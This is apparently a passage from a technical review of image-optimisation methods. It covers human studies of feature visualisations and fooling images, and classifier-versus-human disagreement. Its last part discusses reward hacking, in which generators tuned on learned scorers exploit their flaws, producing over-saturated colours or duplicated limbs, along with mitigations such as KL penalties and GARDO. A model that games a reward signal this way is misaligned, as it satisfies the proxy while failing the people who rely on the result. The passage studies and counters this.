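The ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with photographs. With no references, they were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised references. A second experiment with 23 people had a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for optimised images and 91% for photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy was about 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference.

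The optimised images therefore carried information about the network, though less than the photographs did. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They chose test photographs from the two extremes of each channel's range, so these accuracies are all probably higher than they would be for typical photographs.

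The task also does not test the main advantage people claim for optimised images, that they separate the cause of a response from things that accompany it. Someone can match grass to grass and pick the right photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to the grass or to the cow. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires this distinction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square of 90 × 90 pixels covering a different part. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

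The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. Each crowdworker saw one type of reference. Without any references, accuracy was 60%, perhaps because people can guess that the main object matters. With optimised images it was 67%. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important part. The experts' results were similar. If optimised images isolated causes better than photographs do, participants should have been more accurate with them than with photographs.

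Both studies used the same network and visualisation method, so they cannot show whether the constraint, the maximisation or the network itself limited people's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the results may be explained by the network processing optimised images differently than natural ones.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used an established test of this kind to measure how well people understand single units in a range of networks. The units were no easier to understand in networks that were larger, trained on larger datasets, or designed or trained differently. Fel and colleagues found that MACO's images helped people in a similar task, but they compared this with showing no optimised images, which is an easier standard to beat than showing photographs.

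The VITAL study tested whether people understand what the pictures show, but not whether the pictures help them predict what the network will do. Because VITAL builds each picture from 50 photographs, a fair test of this would compare people who see the picture with people who see the photographs. If the second group predicts the network's behaviour just as well, the optimisation has added little beyond a summary of the photographs.

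The evidence about which units people can predict is tentative. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the first steps of a search that began at a photograph. People tended to predict units with smaller changes more accurately (a rank correlation of −0.36), as expected if nearly linear units are easier to understand. But their accuracy was unrelated to another measure of how straight the search's path was.

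### Experiments that would separate the two contributions

The most direct way to separate the two contributions is to swap the classifier while keeping the constraint, the starting image and the number of steps fixed. Any details that change must depend on the classifier. The 2016 generator experiments with GoogLeNet and a ResNet came close to this, but their generator had learned from AlexNet's features.

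Details that stay the same when the classifier is swapped are harder to interpret. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may both have learned that lions have manes, so a mane in both pictures could come from the classifiers or the constraint. An untrained network with random weights would be a useful control because it has learned nothing about lions. If VITAL's picture still looked like a lion when an untrained network supplied the activations, the likeness would have to come from the reference photographs.

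One can also change what a classifier has learned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did something like this with probes, simple linear classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. For instance, they trained a probe to detect horses using 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples photographs without a horse that the first probe had wrongly labelled "horse".

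The second kind of probe was trained without any examples of its concept, yet its accuracy at detecting that concept averaged 74% over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". So a probe labelled "horse" may respond largely to things that tend to appear with horses. A perfect horse in a visualisation of the second probe might suggest, but would not prove, that the constraint had supplied it, because the mistaken photographs might include cows, and a probe trained on cows could respond to much of a horse.

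Experimenters could avoid this uncertainty by planting a feature themselves. For example, they could train one classifier on photographs in which every lion has a small yellow square in the corner, and a second on photographs with the same squares spread at random over all the classes. They could then test both on ordinary photographs, with and without the square, to check that it raises the "lion" logit only in the first classifier. If it does, a faithful method should include the square when it generates a lion from the first classifier, but not from the second.

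Different constraints would probably fail in different ways. A generator never trained on images with yellow squares might be unable to draw one, and would leave it out of both pictures. VITAL might put the square in both pictures if its reference photographs were marked, unless relevance weighting removed it from the second. If the references were unmarked, it might put the square in neither. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with the wrong colour channels was a partial version of this test, but a change that affects every pixel is easier to detect than a small square.

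People who judge the pictures should not know which classifier produced them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that users who train a probe for a particular concept are prone to confirmation bias, and someone who expects a yellow square may see one in a few yellowish pixels.

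## Whether people see the class that the classifier names

Someone who optimises an image for "lion" may want it to look natural, to show something people can recognise, and to be recognised as a lion. An image can have some of these properties without the others. A child's drawing can be recognisable as a lion without looking like a photograph. A close-up photograph of rust is natural, but many people could not say what it shows. The Weimaraner that AlexNet labelled "sundial" looks natural and is easy to recognise as a dog, but people do not see a sundial in it.

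A naturalness constraint can provide at most the first two properties. It favours images with a high p(x), and since most photographs show something people can name, an image that passes for a photograph usually does too. Whether the image shows the target class depends on p(c|x), and the constraint does not correct the classifier's errors in p(c|x). Even a search restricted to real photographs would have this problem, because classifiers misclassify some of them.

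Only people can say what people see in an image, and their answers depend a good deal on how an experimenter asks.

### Guessing the machine's label

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as mostly unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, with 1,800 participants across eight experiments. In most of the experiments, participants read that a machine had given each image a name, sometimes a surprising one, and tried to guess that name.

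The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. Participants saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

A crude likeness could explain this result, since an orange-yellow blob is closer in colour to a bagel than to a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel", and most participants still did better than guessing. In two further experiments they showed all 48 labels at once. In one of these, they left the machine out of the instructions and just asked, "What is this?"

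They also tested eight of the static images. Each trial showed a label and five photographs of the class, and participants picked the static image that matched the label best. The remaining experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance, and this figure was high throughout. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data. The table shows both.

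| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned images | AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same images | AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
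| 8 static images | Match an image to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | Choose among nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with an altered patch | The machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 objects with altered textures | The machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images should match AlexNet about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on half of the images.

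A simple model helps to compare the experiments. Suppose that people know the machine's label for a share k of the images and guess at random for the rest. With n labels to choose from, their agreement is

k + (1 − k)/n

Suppose people knew the label for a share k of the images and guessed at random on the rest. Agreement with the classifier was 74.2% when people chose between two labels, which gives k ≈ 48%, and 10.1% when they chose among 48, which gives k ≈ 8%. The images were the same, so people can hardly have known six times as many in one experiment as in the other. Most of the success with two labels probably came from ruling out the wrong label.

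Agreement with the classifier also varied widely between images. In the experiments with 48 labels, a few images depicted their class, such as one of a chain-link fence. Others had a feature that fitted several classes, like the repeated rectangles in the image for "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance. People's most common choice of label differed from AlexNet's for at least three-quarters of the images.

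### Choosing among similar labels

In the first of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterned images each, with four labels per image. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the list of 48. For the others, the researchers picked wrong labels naming objects that shared a visible feature with the image. One image, which AlexNet classified as a volcano, contained a bright orange curve, so its wrong labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

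Agreement was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with the similar ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers chose the similar labels by eye to make the task hard, so the lower figure does not describe a typical set of alternatives. But all of these labels were also among the 1,000 that AlexNet chose from, and its confidence was still above 99%. The orange curve was enough for AlexNet to classify the image as "volcano", while people could only narrow the choice to things that are orange and curved.

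Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class. A separate group of people picked the images that looked most and least like the class. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, participants did far better than chance on the most similar images and worse than chance on the least similar. The network's confidence was equal for both sets, so it did not indicate which images people could interpret.

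Participants failed most clearly on static made with gradients. They saw three such images, along with photographs of a class for reference, and picked the image that matched the class. They performed at chance, whether the images were made against AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, and they did not match any single image significantly better than chance. Zhou and Firestone instead used static made by an evolutionary algorithm, and they noticed that many of those images contain a small object-like patch when viewed closely.

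Agreement between networks did not predict agreement with people either. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Two randomly chosen networks would agree on an image more than 90% of the time, but when the choice was among similar labels, a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time, which is below chance.

The two papers disagree less about the data than about what the data imply about human vision. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot represent this difference. The patterned images look more like the class the classifier names than like most other classes, but few of them depict it.

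### Images optimised on robust classifiers

The images discussed so far came from standard networks, but robust classifiers have gradients that look more meaningful to people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether using those gradients to alter images changes what people report seeing.

The experiment used nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, crab and insect. The researchers started from a photograph and optimised it against a ResNet-50, keeping it within a distance of 30 from the original. A change of 30, spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values, would alter each by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories.

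When the search only moved the image away from its original class, about 90% of people's answers were no longer that class. When it aimed for a particular new class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% from guessing. Neither optimising images on a standard ResNet-50 nor mixing in a photograph of the new class, up to the same distance from the original image, had this effect. In follow-up tests, varying how long the images were shown, from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

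People disagree with the model's label for an ordinary adversarial example. Here, the same kind of search often changed the image so much that people chose the model's label too. This is good evidence that a robust classifier's confidence depends on some of the features people use.

However, people needed changes about twice as large to give up the original class as often as a second robust network did. Images made using networks with weak adversarial training affected people much less.

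Images generated from noise show why recognisability and naturalness need separate tests. When the search started from random noise, people chose the target class 70% of the time, more often than when it started from photographs, perhaps because no original object competed with the new one. Yet Gaziv and colleagues report that these images were often unconvincing for some classes. With only nine categories to choose from, people may have needed only a hint of fur or wings to pick the target class.

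### Images on which two classifiers disagree

A search against a single classifier shows whether people tend to follow that classifier. It may miss errors that the search had no particular reason to produce. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for errors by setting two classifiers against each other. For a pair A and B and two classes a and b, they searched from noise for an image with a high value of

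min{ p_A(a|x), p_B(b|x) }

The score is high only when classifier A is confident in one class and classifier B is confident in the other. The version used also requires each classifier to reject the other's class. People cannot agree with both classifiers, so for each such image, at least one classifier disagrees with human judgement.

They applied the method to nine classifiers of handwritten digits and seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. Participants rated how likely it was that each class was present, from 0% to 100%. They could rate every class at zero to report that they saw none of them, which the forced-choice experiments did not allow.

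When both classifiers were ordinary, people generally saw nothing meaningful in the images, even for a digit network trained partly on varied images without digits. When one of the two was robust, people could sometimes see parts of the class it named. According to a later summary by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust classifier in such pairs, but often could not recognise the images when both were robust.

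The classifiers that best predicted people's ratings had learned to model images as well as labels. For digits, the best was a system with a separate image model for each digit. For CIFAR-10, it was the joint energy model of Grathwohl and colleagues, whose logits also represent p(x). The average of the other participants' ratings predicted a participant's ratings better than any classifier did.

The advantage of these two models has limits. On the CIFAR-10 disagreement images alone, the joint energy model was not significantly better than the robust classifiers. On ordinary test images, some networks trained only to classify were best at predicting people's judgements. The digit system reportedly fails on CIFAR-10. The results therefore favour adding an image model to the classifier, but only on small images, and they show no clear advantage over adversarial training.

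### Two robust classifiers and an image generator

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that an unrecognisable image is a somewhat unfair test of how a classifier distinguishes lions from dogs, because it was never trained on images that show no recognisable object. They repeated the disagreement test with a naturalness constraint, searching only among images that BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, can produce.

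The experiment used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Adversarial training had made all four resistant to changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value.

1. Choose two of the four classifiers and give each a different target class, say "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Start with a random input to the generator. It consists of 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of the two classes.
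3. Produce 22 variations of the input, generate their images and score each one by log p_1(A|x) + log p_2(B|x), where A and B are the two targets.
4. Move the search towards the inputs that scored best, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The method limits the 128 numbers to about the size of those used to train BigGAN, which helps keep the images ordinary. It uses no gradients, so it cannot depend on the peculiarities of any classifier's gradient.

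The researchers used eight ImageNet classes: four animals (including the lion and a species of frog) and four vehicles (including the race car and a type of ship). For each pair of classifiers and each assignment of classes, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement. With six pairs of classifiers and 56 assignments, this gave 1,008 images. All of them contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous or hard to describe.

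Sixty participants each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from opposing classifiers.

The table shows each classifier's accuracy on photographs, with and without an attack, and how often it agreed with participants on the images made to target it.

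| Classifier | Photographs | Photographs under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

None of the agreement figures differed significantly from the 50% that guessing would give. However, the participants were not guessing, because the majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

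The classifiers also disagreed with people about unambiguous pictures. Where all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of images. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them on 48.0% to 52.6% of images, while other people's majority answer was right more than 92% of the time. On a measure from −1 to 1 that also took confidence into account, the relation was weak for ConvNeXt-L (0.15) and ResNet-101 (0.10), and not statistically significant for the two transformers.

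### What the design forces and what it leaves open

These results may look like a product of the method. The two classifiers always disagree and people have only two choices, so each answer matches exactly one of the pair. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be close to 50%, whatever people answer. (The four figures in the table average exactly 50.0%.)

The design does not force each classifier's agreement with people to 50%, though. If one classifier had matched people's judgements, people would have chosen its label on most of the images that targeted it, and the other three would have fallen well below 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating answers from each classifier's own probabilities in turn, with as much variation between participants as in the real data. The classifier that supplied the probabilities agreed with the simulated answers 85.5% to 87.9%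 of the time. None of the four agreed with real people nearly that often, so none was a good model of human judgement on these images.

The experiment shows that a search can find confident errors for every pair of classifiers and every assignment of the eight classes, even with a generator as the constraint. Because the search looks for images on which one of the pair is wrong, four equally good classifiers would score about 50% each whether their errors were common or rare. A score near 50% therefore does not mean that a robust classifier is wrong about half of all natural-looking images.

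Classifiers that played no part in making an image give a better estimate of the general gap between classifiers and people, because their average agreement with people is not fixed. Each of the four classifiers, when tested on images made with the other three, agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Those with higher accuracy under attack agreed with people no more often than the rest.

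Even these images are a hard sample, because two robust classifiers had already disagreed about each one. The 67.3% is therefore probably lower than it would be for ordinary photographs, but it can still be fairly compared with the 81.3%, since people judged the same images.

Reznik and colleagues state several limits. They tested only one definition of robustness, a maximum change of 4/255 to each value. They used classifiers that others had trained in different ways, so they cannot say what caused the differences between the classifiers. They had only one trained copy of each, and another copy of the same design might make different errors. They also could not run such a search against an individual person, whose vision might have its own peculiar errors.

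The first of these limits may explain part of the difference from Gaziv and colleagues' more encouraging results. Their main classifier was trained to resist changes of a limited total size. Classifiers trained with a limit on the change to each value, as in the later study, had a significantly weaker effect on people. The two studies also tested different things. A classifier can share enough features with people to turn a dog into a recognisable bird and still place the boundary between the two classes differently from people.

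The forced choice also limits the result, because participants could not answer "neither" or "both", although the generator was mixing the two classes. People could have agreed partly because of colour or background, as they did with the patterned fooling images, though their many certain answers make it less likely that these cues explain all the agreement. The experiment shows which class people thought fitted better, but not whether they would have named it without being offered it as an option.

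### Natural-looking images that classifiers misname

Diffusion models are stronger image priors than BigGAN, but they also do not ensure that people see the class the classifier names. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) used them to produce realistic pictures that were meant to show one class but that a classifier assigned to another. Many of the *NatADiff* images also misled classifiers that were not used to make them, including transformers and two adversarially trained networks.

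Faint patterns that suit one set of weights would not normally carry over so widely. Collins and colleagues point instead to visible cues that many classifiers have learned to rely on. A network that associates sharks with the sea may misclassify a photograph of a shark lying on sand. Because the photograph is real, a penalty on unnatural images cannot remove this error. A better image prior might even make the search more likely to find such errors, by ruling out the static that would otherwise be easier to find.

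It is hard to tell how many of these pictures are true errors. The usual measure counts a success whenever the classifier's answer differs from the class the generator was supposed to draw. Dai and colleagues warn that the picture may have changed to the other class, in which case the classifier is right. They found this a particular risk with GANs. The *NatADiff* images often blend features of two classes, so some people might reasonably choose either. The paper's main comparisons rely on classifiers' answers, FID and the Inception Score, none of which measures what a person would call the picture.

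### Human labels and better classifiers

The studies of disagreement and misnaming deliberately looked for failures. They show that natural-looking images with the wrong content exist, but not how often simply maximising confidence in "lion" under a good constraint produces one. Measuring that would require people to label a random sample of images made this way, not selected for appearance or for disagreement between classifiers.

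The participants should not know the target class. They could first name what they see in their own words, then choose from a long list that includes similar classes and "none of these", and separately rate how natural the image looks. Mixing in real photographs and fooling images would show how well the questions work. The free descriptions that Görgün and colleagues collected for VITAL come close to the first step. But VITAL does not maximise the classifier's confidence, so its good results do not show whether people would recognise the target class in images from methods that do.

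The other open test concerns generative classifiers, which estimate how probable an image is within each class, p(x|c), and choose the class with the highest value. Unlike softmax outputs, these values can be low for every class at once. Reznik and colleagues consider generative classifiers promising, citing the results on digits and CIFAR-10 and 2024 work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, who used text-to-image models as classifiers and found that they made errors much like people's. But Golan and colleagues note that generative models can assign high probability to unfamiliar images whose simple statistics, such as average colour and contrast, resemble those of the training data.

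Nobody has yet shown whether generative classifiers divide ImageNet's classes more like people do. Testing one on the existing 1,008 images, and comparing its agreement with people to the 81.3% agreement between participants, would be a start. But it would not be enough, because the robust classifiers also appeared to do much better on images that targeted other networks. A harder test is to make new images that a generative classifier and a robust one label differently. If the generative classifier's judgements are closer to people's, people should choose its label for clearly more than half of these images.

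## Whether the constraint holds when optimisation gets stronger

Classifiers' labels often differ from what people see in an image, so some developers train a model on people's judgements directly. This learned scorer, or reward model, might predict which of two pictures people would prefer, or how well a picture fits a caption. Developers then tune an image generator to produce pictures that score highly. Like the classifier in the earlier searches, the scorer is fixed, and optimising strongly for its score also tends to produce pictures that score well but look wrong.

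### From one image to a whole generator

The earlier searches changed the pixels of one image, or the input of a generator that stayed fixed. Tuning changes the generator's weights, so it affects every image the generator makes afterwards. GRPO is a common tuning procedure.

1. Give the generator a caption and have it produce a group of images, for example 24.
2. Run the scorer on each image.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each image's score, and usually divide the result by the group's standard deviation.
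4. Change the generator's weights slightly, so that images with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable.
5. Repeat with other captions.

When a search changed only a generator's input, the generator served as the naturalness constraint. Here the optimisation can gradually remove that constraint because it changes the generator.

The scorer has much the same limits as a classifier. It learned from a finite set of pictures, and its ratings of very different pictures are a by-product of fitting that set. As training raises the scores, the generator may produce more pictures whose ratings are unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls it reward hacking when maximising the score makes the generator worse by the standard people care about.

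### What the scorers missed

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator that comes in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of three scorers, and on a combination of the first two:

- HPS, a version of CLIP that predicts human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
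- ORM, a language model that can process images and judges whether a picture fits its caption

The effects differed by scorer. Training with HPS led to over-saturated colours, and the other measures of quality began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The object detector and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All four kinds of training also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Tuning of this kind evidently still exploits a scorer's flaws, even though it needs no gradient from the scorer. Earlier researchers had suggested that working without the gradient would make those flaws harder to exploit.

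To find out why the scorers allowed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same caption, but people had judged that only one contained artefacts. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score.

| Scorer | What it rates | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
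| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Fit to the caption | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and fit | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | Absence of artefacts | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and two of the scorers scored the flawed image higher than the clean one more often than not. The object detector mostly gave ties, which is reasonable for its purpose, since a handbag with a distorted handle is still a handbag. But a tie doesn't penalise the generator for the distortion.

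### A scorer for artefacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The researchers used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question several times, without retraining the model. The procedure used about 200 labelled images to find the wording that best separated clean images from flawed ones. Counting ties as half, ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, against 68% for the next best scorer. The 80% figure would be too high if the procedure had refined the question on the images in those pairs.

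They then added ArtifactReward to each kind of training. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rated the realism of the resulting pictures on a benchmark called WISE, where higher scores are better.

| Scorer used in training | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
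| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised the realism ratings in every case, but it usually lowered the aesthetic ratings of generators trained with HPS. The ratings came from GPT-4o, another learned model, which may miss some of the same faults as ArtifactReward. People labelled only the pairs, not the pictures from the tuned generators.

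Tuning on HPS alone raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller generator, despite the artefacts, but lowered it for the larger one. The smaller generator started from a much lower level and perhaps had more to gain before the scorer's flaws began to matter. Training on Grounding DINO alone also raised the smaller generator's rating and lowered the larger one's. If one accepts GPT-4o's rating as the standard, only these two runs of the larger generator would count as reward hacking by He and colleagues' definition.

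ArtifactReward is also a fixed model, so a generator could in principle learn to exploit it as well.

### The KL penalty

The usual defence does not involve a better scorer. It adds a cost for moving away from the original generator. Let π be the distribution of images from the tuned generator for a given caption, π_ref the distribution from the original, and r(x) the score. Training then aims to

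maximise E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π(x) − log π_ref(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the tuned generator produces images that the original would rarely have produced.

Writing the objective out shows why this is a naturalness constraint:

E_π[r(x) + β log π_ref(x)] − β E_π[log π(x)]

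The term β log π_ref(x) corresponds to log p(x) in Bayes' rule, with the original generator as the image prior. The last term favours variety; without it, the best generator would produce the same highest-scoring image every time.

The best possible distribution has a simple form, which He and colleagues use in their argument:

p*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If r(x) were log p(c|x), then 1/β would be the weight s on the classifier.

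For two images x₁ and x₂, the formula gives

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁) / π_ref(x₂)] × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

For example, suppose the original generator produces a flawed picture a thousandth as often as a clean one, but the scorer rates the flawed picture 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the exponential is about 148, so in the best distribution the flawed picture is still only about a seventh as common as the clean one. With β = 0.05, the exponential is about 22,000 and the flawed picture becomes 22 times as common as the clean one, so a fairly small change in the penalty can decide whether the constraint holds.

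The penalty also does nothing about faults that the original generator often makes, because it keeps the new generator close to the original, which is not quite the same as keeping it close to photographs. If duplicated limbs are already common, π_ref is high for them, and only the score can discourage them.

### Applying the penalty to some of the images

He and colleagues accept that the penalty prevents reward hacking but argue that applying it uniformly to all images slows learning and makes the generator less likely to produce good images that the original generator rarely made. They think only images with undeservedly high scores need a penalty.

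Their method, GARDO, looks for such images by comparing the main score with two others, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. For each image, GARDO takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the main score and subtracts the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the main score but an average of 30% on the others has a difference of 0.65, which suggests that the main score is wrong. GARDO first applies the penalty to the 10% of images with the largest differences, and adapts this share during training.

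GARDO also replaces π_ref with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 gradient steps if it doesn't. It gives extra weight to high-scoring images that look different from the rest of their group.

He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference scorers that were not used in training. Variety measures how much the images generated for the same caption differ from each other.

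| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the extra weight for variety | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The run without a penalty reached a high GenEval score, but its HPSv3 rating fell sharply. The run with a uniform penalty kept its preference ratings up but reached only 0.81 on GenEval. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and lost much less on HPSv3, ending slightly below the original generator.

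A separate test supports the criticism that a uniform penalty limits how much a generator can improve. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the generator had to draw ten. It succeeded 1% of the time before this training, 9% after training with a uniform penalty of β = 0.04, 28% after training without a penalty and 38% after training with GARDO.

Part of the trouble came from step 3 of the training procedure. If two images score 0.501 and 0.499, dividing by the standard deviation makes their difference as large as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1, so training can amplify noise in the scorer. He and colleagues found that leaving out the division helped a little, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 with no penalty.

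GARDO regularly replaces π_ref, so its penalty is a weaker naturalness constraint than it appears from the formula. The penalty limits how far the generator moves between resets but not its total distance from the original generator, which could grow over many resets. The two extra scorers may therefore provide much of the constraint.

### Whether the penalty only delays the flaws

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) suggests a more basic objection, that the KL penalty delays the flaws but does not fix the scorer. Their method trains a second network, a critic, to predict the final score from a half-finished image, which helps identify the denoising steps that improved the result. When they used it, the familiar faults appeared, with preference scorers leading to recurring styles and colours and GenEval to missing backgrounds. They report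 that the KL penalty slowed the rise in the score, but that runs with and without it had similar flaws once they reached similar scores.

The claim is rightly about how the pictures look, but whether they are "similar" depends a good deal on the viewer's judgement. He and colleagues provide relevant numbers. They also tuned the generator with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, and ran the version with a uniform penalty for three times as long.

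| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 4.87 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 22.59 | 5.23 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps with the uniform penalty, GenEval rose and the other three ratings fell, as one would expect if the penalty only delays the damage. At the end, GenEval was 0.90, close to the 0.94 of the run without a penalty. The two runs' final PickScore ratings were nearly the same, which fits Liang and colleagues' account, but HPSv3 was 10.04 with the penalty and 5.66 without it, which does not. This gap may be partly due to the small difference in GenEval, since quality could fall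 steeply over the last few points.

Theory suggests that runs with and without a penalty should differ somewhat. Among distributions with the same average score, p* has the smallest KL divergence from the original generator. A penalised run that has settled at its optimum has therefore moved no further than its score required, whereas a run without a penalty may have. If the score ignores backgrounds, for instance, only the penalty counts against changing them.

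Even the smallest possible change to the generator can be a bad one. If a preference scorer gives its highest ratings only to garish pictures, every generator with a high enough average score will produce garish pictures, whatever the penalty. So whether the constraint holds may depend on the scorer and on how high the score goes. A strong penalty can also stop the score from getting that high, in which case the constraint holds because it has prevented strong optimisation.

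### Several scorers

Liang and colleagues prefer to train on several scorers at once. When they added HPS to GenEval, the generator still drew the right objects but produced richer scenes and more natural compositions. The reasoning is that a picture with an empty background may pass GenEval's object detector but will get a lower score from a preference scorer such as HPS. They say that using several scorers reduces and delays reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and that training should still stop early. They reach a similar conclusion about the KL penalty, though they consider the extra scorer more useful.

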